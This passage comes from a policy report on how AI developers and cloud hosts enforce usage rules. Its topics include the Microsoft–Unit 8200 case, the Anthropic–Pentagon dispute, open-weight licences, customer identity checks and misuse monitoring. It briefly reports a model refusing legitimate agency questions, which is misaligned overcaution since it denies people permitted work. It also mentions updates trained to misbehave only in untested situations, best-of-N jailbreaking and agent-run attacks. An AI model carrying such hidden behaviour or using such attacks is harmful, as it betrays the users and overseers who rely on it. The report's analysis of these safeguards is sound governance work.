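| Open-weight licence | Usually only the user, unless the use becomes public | Developer, by ending the licence or going to court | Proof of who used the model and for what |

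### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to the newspaper's sources, the unit had obtained the calls through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. It appointed the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

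Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any of the Israeli defence ministry's content, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not do so in such an investigation. The records contained evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Smith said this evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's report.

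Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Davies and Abraham (2025) identified the customer as Unit 8200, the Israeli military's elite spy agency, in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*. According to their sources, Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms of service.

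Business records can show how much storage a customer rents and which services it pays for, but they reveal little about what the files contain. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The case shows that a host can enforce a rule without reading customers' data, but Microsoft probably needed someone outside the company to describe the use first. If no insider had disclosed a similar project, it might have looked like any other large storage account.

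The review also gave the customer time to move its data, because seven weeks passed between the Guardian's first report and Smith's message. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes, which the unit hastily moved after publication. CBS News reports that intelligence sources told the Guardian the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, and that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's request for comment. If the sources are right, Microsoft's withdrawal of the service didn't stop the surveillance.

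Even so, Microsoft had a power that many suppliers lack, because it hosted the service as well as writing the terms. Lawfare describes the decision as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" against state surveillance programmes.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic had no such switch in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. It gets the models through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those companies agreed to a usage policy less strict than Anthropic's commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations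 and some intelligence collection, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the two bans and could not see directly whether the department was following them.

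In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. Large customers can also impose conditions, and this term conflicted directly with Anthropic's policy.

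Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it did not accept these limits.

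The department argued that the government should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander could reasonably object to having to reach a supplier by phone before making an exception.

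The disagreement is over whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. If the law lags behind what AI can do, a condition based only on legality permits any use that legislators failed to foresee. But a supplier that decides what its own ban covers can delay an operation even if it has no technical control, because a contractor may stop work for fear of breaching its contract. Both problems remain even if the other side acts in good faith.

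#### The designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

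The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. One, Section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a source from sensitive national security systems because an "adversary may sabotage" them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

#### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable the model

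In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in a declaration that the company only provides the model, and that once it is deployed, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the cloud companies and the department test before approving it.

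This is the company's own evidence, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. Michael repeated his warning about a shutdown in a declaration of 17 March, but he discussed only the risk from updates in a second declaration a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

A developer could more plausibly sabotage a model through an update than through a remote switch. Tests use a limited number of prompts, so a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in situations the testers never try. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that many of the department's IT suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. The risk exists whenever the department depends on an outside developer,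 and removing Anthropic's usage policy would not reduce it.

#### Two courts, two results

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin also held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a risk as the section defines it. The government had already conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

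The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the FASCSA designation separately. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

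According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that FASCSA does not require malice and that the secretary's judgement only had to be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had declined to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government had dropped its claim about post-deployment manipulation.

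Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the California ruling. The refusals it describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. On military operations, the ruling describes a conversation between an Anthropic executive and one of the department's software suppliers, in which the executive questioned a use of Claude. Amodei then confirmed to the department that the company had no objection. However, a refusal at the wrong moment could still lead to deaths whatever its cause, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that concern as reasonable.

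On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards, since the department could punish any it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), the last reported step before December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

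Anthropic's victory in California does not, for now, restore its place in defence contracts. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the appeals ruling still lets the department remove the company's products from its systems. The dispute also affected customers outside it. Before the California court first blocked the measures in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A company that builds on a model should therefore find out whether its own customers will accept the developer's conditions, and whether they might later demand terms that the developer refuses.

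### Licences on open-weight models

When users download a model's weights, the developer lacks the control that Microsoft has over its service and usually has no business relationship with them. Some developers still attach detailed conditions, while others have largely given up on restricting use.

| Model and licence | Limits on use | What must pass to the next user | Developer's main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
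| Meta's Llama 3.1, community licence | Bans listed uses, including military use and espionage; the largest companies need separate permission | A copy of the licence | End the licence, after which the user must delete the model |
| Google's Gemma 3, Gemma terms | Bans listed uses | The bans, as an enforceable term of the next contract | Restrict use or end the agreement |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, modified MIT licence | No bans by purpose; very large commercial products must display the model's name | The copyright and licence notice | Legal action over the missing name or notice |
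| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Apache 2.0 | No bans by purpose; a short separate policy requires users to obey the law | A copy of the licence | Little beyond ordinary copyright claims |

Google's terms come closest to the flow-down clauses in cloud contracts, because each distributor must bind the next user. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely. That may work for a copy on Google's own cloud, but a downloaded file gives Google no connection to the machine that runs it. Meta's deletion rule is also hard to enforce, because it relies on the person who broke the licence to delete the model.

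The best-known breach led to no visible enforcement. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but the researchers already had the weights on their machines. The public learned of the project because the researchers had published a paper about it. Without that paper, Meta would have had no evidence of the breach.

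These licences probably have more influence on companies with lawyers, auditors and assets to lose. A bank's legal department may refuse to approve a model whose licence forbids the planned use, even if Meta would never find out. A cloud company that hosts the model must also consider its own contract with Meta or its customers, and can remove its copy. In practice, a strict licence restrains a criminal or a foreign military little more than a permissive one does.

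### Writing a condition that somebody can enforce

Suppose a city buys an AI assistant from a reseller, which runs the model on another company's cloud. The model's developer forbids using it for mass surveillance, and the city, reseller, cloud provider and developer all want a rule they can apply without a public dispute.

A ban on "mass surveillance" is too vague on its own. The contract could instead forbid using the model to identify, track or profile residents who are not named in a warrant or an open investigation. It should also list permitted uses, such as counting vehicles at a junction, and decide exceptions in advance. If urgent exceptions are unavoidable, city officials need a written test they can apply immediately without calling the developer, and their decisions should be reviewed afterwards.

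**Observable sign of breach.** The enforcer must be able to see signs of a breach without breaking its privacy promises. In this example, a sign could be a connection between the assistant and the city's camera archive, or a sudden rise in requests containing photographs. Either would justify questions but would not prove a breach. If neither the developer nor the host can see the traffic, as with Claude Gov, the contract should require the customer to keep logs and let an independent auditor inspect them.

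Usage conditions need a named enforcer, and the cloud company is the obvious choice because it can suspend the service. Its contract with the developer should state how quickly it must investigate a complaint and what happens if it disagrees. Without those terms, the developer must persuade another business to lose a customer. Suspending an account also achieves little if the city's contractor can open a new one under another name, so enforcement depends partly on identity checks.

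The city should receive notice of the allegation, with the evidence, at an address that someone reads, and have a fixed time to reply. But notice can help a guilty customer move its data or delete its logs. For a serious allegation, the contract could let the host immediately suspend only the disputed function and require both sides to preserve their records. A city's emergency services might depend on the same account, so Microsoft's decision to disable some subscriptions and leave others running is a useful precedent.

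Someone outside the original dispute should hear the appeal and be able to restore the service. The Pentagon's process shows what to avoid. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assigned that task to a different official. Anthropic then had 30 days to appeal a designation that had already taken effect. A cloud customer should get a fairer process from its supplier, and can ask for one before signing a contract.

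The city should promise to follow the same rule on any backup service that runs the model, and to keep the relevant logs after a contract ends. The developer should put matching terms in its agreements with every cloud company that offers the model. These terms would prevent a customer from escaping the rule by moving the model to another cloud. They would cover a switch to another developer's model only if the city had accepted the rule for the whole project, whichever model it uses. Either a reseller or the city council that approves the budget could write the condition that way.

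## Identifying customers of cloud computing and of models

Identity checks make it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name. They also let a host apply rules about who may use a model, such as a ban on customers from a certain country. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is, judge the risk and keep that judgement current. US banks have had to follow such rules for decades, and most KYC proposals for AI borrow from them.

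### The KYC procedure

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' procedure to companies that rent out computing power. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Identify the customer. A company supplies its name, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
2. Verify these details against a source that the customer doesn't control, such as a government register.
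3. Find the real owner. Under US rules, a company's "beneficial owner" is anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of it, or who has substantial control over it in another way.
4. Rate the risk. Warning signs include an owner on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin and an order much larger than the stated purpose needs.
5. Watch for change, such as new owners or a sudden rise in use.
6. Report a high-risk customer to the authorities or refuse the business, as the rules require, and keep a record of the decision.

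Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 accelerators to develop drugs. The company register confirms that the company exists. A holding company owns 60% of it, and one man owns half of the holding company, so his indirect share is 30% and the provider must identify him too. He isn't on any sanctions list, so the provider rates the order as an ordinary risk and accepts it. If the company asks for 10,000 accelerators six months later, the provider should find out why before supplying them.

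None of these steps reveals what a customer intends, so a criminal with a clean record will pass them all. But a verified name makes a suspension harder to evade and gives investigators someone to question.

Banking also shows that KYC duties need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks filed far more reports, and customers made much more effort to avoid being reported.

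### What compute providers and model sellers can know

A compute provider and a company that sells access to a model can both follow this procedure, but they have different information.

| Question | Compute provider | Company that sells access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paying? | Usually well known for large orders, which sales staff negotiate | Often only an email address and a payment card |
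| How much hardware does the customer use? | Known from the bill | Known only for this model, as tokens |
| Which model is running? | Usually unknown | Known |
| What is the model doing? | At most, whether it is training or answering requests | Visible in prompts and answers, if the terms allow anyone to read them |
| Who are the end users? | Unknown if the customer resells the capacity | Unknown if the customer builds a product on the model |

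Some misuse is visible only when the compute provider's information about a customer is combined with the model developer's. A company that secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers might look to Anthropic like many unrelated small customers, while its compute provider would see a properly registered company doing a normal training run.

Who can check a customer's identity depends on how the model is hosted. A developer holds the account records for its own service, but AWS holds them for Bedrock, so Anthropic depends on AWS to know who is using its models there. A supplier of disconnected machines can check the buyer before the sale but cannot see who uses the machines later. People can often download open weights without proving who they are. If they then rent hardware to run the model, only the compute provider is in a position to identify them, and if they use their own hardware,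 no company is in a position to do so.

### Four roles for compute providers

Egan and Heim prefer know-your-customer (KYC) checks on cloud customers to a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A company that buys chips keeps them, but a cloud provider can see how much computing power a renter uses and cut off access at any time. A ban would also encourage China to build its own supply and reduce the US share of the cloud market.

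The scheme applies only to customers whose total use exceeds a threshold, measured in operations. The suggested starting threshold is about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, which only a few models had reached in 2023. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, an accelerator that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and spends 30% of its capacity on useful work, performs about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. A customer would reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 93 million chip-hours. The provider would get warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end the customer's access at 100% if the checks were still incomplete.

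Customers might respond by splitting a project between several accounts or providers. Bank customers split their cash transactions in the same way when banks had to report those above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two companies have in common. US competition law may restrict such cooperation, so Egan and Heim ask the authorities to publish guidance.

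*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a compute provider could have in AI regulation. As a securer, it protects the model's weights and the data centre from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and some of the customer's claims, for example that a training run stayed below a legal limit. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends access for a customer that breaks the rules.

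Mistakes become more serious when a provider enforces rules as well as keeping records, because wrongly cutting off access can close a hospital's booking system, whereas a wrong entry in a file does little harm until someone relies on it. A provider can also have a conflict of interest, because some of the largest develop AI models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own data centres, so that it cannot avoid them by calling the work internal.

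### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell what type of work a customer is doing, and how much, without reading the customer's code or data. The two main types of work leave different traces.

Training a large model uses thousands of connected accelerators. Each one does part of the calculation and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the customer orders a single cluster with very fast internal connections and keeps it busy for weeks. Inference is much easier to divide. A server with a few accelerators can answer a request by itself, and a growing service adds more servers, which have little need to communicate with each other. Their workload tends to rise and fall with users' waking hours, and they constantly send and receive small amounts of data over the internet.

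A cloud provider already knows from its order and billing records how many chips a customer used, what type they were, how they were connected and for how long they were used. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested adding patterns of network traffic, but described this as future work. If a customer said it was running a chatbot but ordered 5,000 tightly connected accelerators and used them at full capacity day and night, the provider would have good reason to ask questions.

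The method is less reliable in mixed cases. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers during training and learns from their scores, so part of the training looks like inference. A company that uses a model to summarise millions of documents overnight can produce the steady load of a training run. Customers could also disguise their work, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

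Even a correct classification doesn't show which model is running. The provider can't tell from a bill whether a small group of servers is running a translation tool or a model with its refusals removed. It also can't confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the code and data or technical proof from the customer.

### The US proposal of January 2024

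In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a general KYC duty for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets and then moved to new servers before investigators could identify them.

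The draft covered infrastructure as a service, which means renting computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. It also covered free trials. Each provider would collect at least a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It would collect the same details for beneficial owners, using the same 25% test that banks use.

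Providers would have to verify only foreign customers and owners. They could use any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the person was, and BIS decided against requiring national identity numbers. Each provider would also need a plan for customers it could not verify, including when to close the account and how to help honest customers who failed the check. Resellers would have to identify their customers too, and American resellers could adopt the programme of the cloud company whose services they sold.

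A second part of the draft would require providers to report any foreign customer whose transaction could allow it to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later.

Neither part would have covered most sales of access to finished models. A customer that sends prompts to Claude through Bedrock cannot install its own software there, so the service doesn't appear to meet the draft's definition. The same customer would be covered if it rented an AWS server to run an open-weight model.

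The rule appears never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no public sign of a final version since. The part about AI training relied on an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rely on a January 2021 order, which a notice in the Federal Register (2026) still cited in March 2026. The government could probably revive the identity checks under that order but would need another legal basis for the AI reports.

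### The rule on renting chips from abroad

In November 2026, the government introduced a narrower duty through export controls. Since October 2022, the US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to meet this demand.

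An interim final rule, which applies immediately while the government collects comments, took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will give certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre that already has the chips begins to use them in this way.

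The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. BIS adds up all the access that covered companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share their work. A data centre in Malaysia that rents 400 H100s to each of two companies with Chinese parents would therefore be over the limit.

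To comply with the rule, chip sellers have to know who their customers' customers are, and they cannot protect themselves by failing to ask. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns its customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule more strictly and says that the exporter is presumed in that case to know of a violation.

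Data centres that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Nvidia had already told customers it would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

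#### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over these rentals, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that authority. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

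The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and impose penalties. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House approved the bill on 12 January by 369 votes to 22. In mid-November it was still waiting for the Senate. The think tank IAPS had criticised the draft for defining cloud services too narrowly, and its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a wider definition. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence bill. The Act was still not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

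In June 2026, two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). This would help providers that have suspicions but fear breaking their promises to customers, though it would not help with providers that prefer not to look for misuse.

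### Why training thresholds miss most deployment

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations comes from the revoked order of October 2023, which used it to decide which training runs developers had to report. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. Consider one server with eight accelerators, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 30% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds):

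$$8\times10^{15}\times0.30\times2{,}592{,}000\approx6.2\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

This is about 16,000 times below the threshold. The server would have to run for roughly 1,300 years to reach it.

The same server can run a very capable model. If each of its eight accelerators has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they have 640. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which leaves room for intermediate results. Generating a token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses, and a mixture-of-experts model of this size might use 30 billion weights per token. At 60 billion operations per token, a month of computation would produce about 100 billion tokens. A real server would produce far fewer, because fetching the weights from memory slows it down. But even a twentieth of that is 5 billion tokens, or 5 million answers of 1,000 tokens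 each.

Anyone planning a scam or a cyberattack with an open-weight model would therefore use far less computing power than a training threshold is set to catch. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme covers the development of models, and they leave inference for later work. They also say that some dangerous models need little computing power even to train and require other safeguards.

Lowering the threshold enough to include the eight-chip server would not solve the problem. Every customer that rented one for a month, including universities and small software firms, would then need a full investigation, and the few dangerous ones would be hard to find among them. The harm a model can do also depends on its capabilities and what people ask of it, and the number of operations measures neither.

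The November 2026 rule catches deployment better, because it limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, whether for training or inference. At 30% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the limit is much lower than the old training threshold. WilmerHale says exporters may also have to consider whether a permitted customer is using the chips to provide AI models to a Chinese company. But the limit is more than 90 times the computing power of the eight-chip server, and it applies only to customers linked to the listed countries.

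### Identity checks for access to models

A company that sells access to a model can base its customer checks on what the model can do, which a compute provider usually cannot. Ordinary chat accounts typically need little more than an email address or telephone number, plus a payment card for paid plans. OpenAI can ask an organisation for a representative's government-issued identity document before giving it access to the most advanced models through the programming interface.

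Developers also limit access by region. They publish lists of supported countries and check them against the customer's IP address, phone number and billing details. These details show roughly where a customer is, though a customer can hide its location by sending its traffic through another country. They do not show nationality, and the lack of a nationality check became important when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026.

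Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. This limit differs from the ownership tests in US rules. If a Chinese company owned 40% of the drug developer in Singapore, and the founder and an American fund owned 30% each, Anthropic's test would not exclude the developer. Under the banks' rule, the provider would have to identify the founder and anyone who controls enough of the company through the other two shareholders, but could still accept the developer as a customer. The November 2026 rule would apply only if the Chinese shareholder counted as the ultimate parent. A company that sells AI services internationally should record each customer's full ownership structure, because the result of one test does not determine the results of the others.

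Trusted-access programmes give verified customers capabilities that others don't get. In cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker may send the same request, for example to find a weakness in a program and show how to exploit it. A classifier that checks only the request must either block both or allow both. If the model's developer knows that one of them works for a security company and has permission to test the program, it can allow that person's request and block the other.

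OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. Members face fewer automatic blocks on legitimate security work but are still forbidden to steal data, create malware for attacks or test systems without permission. Anthropic was more selective at first. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of named partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It later restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way.

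OpenAI's approach can reach an independent researcher who maintains a widely used program alone, but it also makes a false or stolen identity more valuable. Anthropic can investigate a few dozen organisations much more thoroughly, but it leaves out most of the people who defend small companies and hospitals. Both approaches check the person or organisation that joined, not everyone who might later get hold of the account, so companies in these programmes need to protect their login details and remove access for employees who leave.

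These programmes also depend on the host. On a third-party cloud, the developer and the host must agree on who approves customers, and the host must give only approved accounts access to the less restricted model. If the model runs on a customer's own machines or its weights have been downloaded, the developer cannot enforce this limit.

### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said their purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to a Chinese developer had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Both companies have a commercial interest in restricting these competitors, and outsiders cannot check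 the figures because only the companies have the account records.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, about as many as an ordinary customer might have in a few months. Checking accounts one at a time would probably not have revealed the operation. A developer has to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar requests at the same time, which is as much a part of monitoring as of KYC.

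Stricter identity checks would make such an operation more expensive, because each account would need a different person or company that could pass. They would be less effective against a reseller that passes the check and then sells access to anyone, so a developer's contract with a reseller should require it to identify its own customers and to provide their details when the developer investigates abuse. In the earlier example of the city and its AI assistant, the reseller should know which contractor uses each account and tell the host when this changes.

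### Privacy, cost and displacement

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the government that its proposed rule would harm users around the world who value their privacy. The rule required verification only for foreigners, but a provider would first have to collect information from everyone to find out who was foreign. A journalist or political activist who rents a server could be in danger if these records leaked or a government demanded them. BIS recognised part of the problem and asked whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American.

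Egan and Heim's scheme avoids most of this because it affects only a few very large customers and uses billing data that providers already hold. But its high threshold leaves out small customers, including nearly everyone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server. A general duty to identify customers would cover them but would give them less privacy.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The think tank ITIF agreed with the government's aim but also expected the measures to be ineffective (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). Banking gives some reason for concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, yet criminals still used shell companies to hide their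 identities.

That figure is a poor guide to a scheme for large orders of computing power. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars on accelerators usually has to negotiate with sales staff, who already check that the customer can pay. Adding an ownership check would cost little by comparison. The Chamber's objection is stronger for cheap accounts that customers open online in a few minutes. The check could cost more than the provider earns from such an account, and a determined attacker could use someone else's identity.

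The remaining objection is that customers will move to hosts that don't check their identity. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk and want the US to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, as governments did for banks through the Financial Action Task Force. The 2024 draft was weak on this point because it did not treat an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers. The November 2026 rule is harder to avoid by changing hosts because its duties apply wherever the chips are. But it gives customers a reason to look for chips outside US control, and it does not affect small deployments.

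Whether identity checks on access to models drive customers elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. A customer that fails OpenAI's or Anthropic's check can download an open-weight model and run it without one. This makes strict KYC hard to justify for a model no more capable than the open-weight ones, since it would inconvenience honest customers while those it was meant to stop switched to another model. Strict KYC is much more useful for a model with dangerous capabilities that are not available elsewhere, but only until an open-weight model matches them.

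Egan and Heim suggest two levels of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those above the computing threshold. Because a capable model needs so little hardware, thorough checks should also apply to anyone who wants a model with unusually dangerous capabilities or reduced safeguards, however little they plan to use it. The company selling access to the model would have to make these checks, because the compute provider can't tell from its bills which model is running.

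## Monitoring misuse across several clouds

A customer who has passed every identity check can still misuse a model, and so can someone who steals that customer's login. Somebody has to look at the requests to notice either. When a model is available from its developer and from three outside clouds, up to four companies may each see part of the traffic.

### Checks during a request and review afterwards

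A safety classifier like the ones on Fable 5 scores each prompt or answer during the request, so it can stop harm before it happens. It needs no stored data because it can discard the text afterwards. But it scores each request separately, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

A company can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Stolen credentials are harder to spot. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests from a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so the thief stands out only against the account's usual behaviour. Attackers can also divide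 the work among AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

This later review needs records, but not always the full text of prompts and answers. To count how often an account triggers a classifier, a company needs to keep only the scores and account numbers. As late as 3 June 2026, AWS described such a system for Bedrock. It stored no prompts or answers and had no human reviewers, but used classifier scores to find recurring behaviour and could share them with the models' developers.

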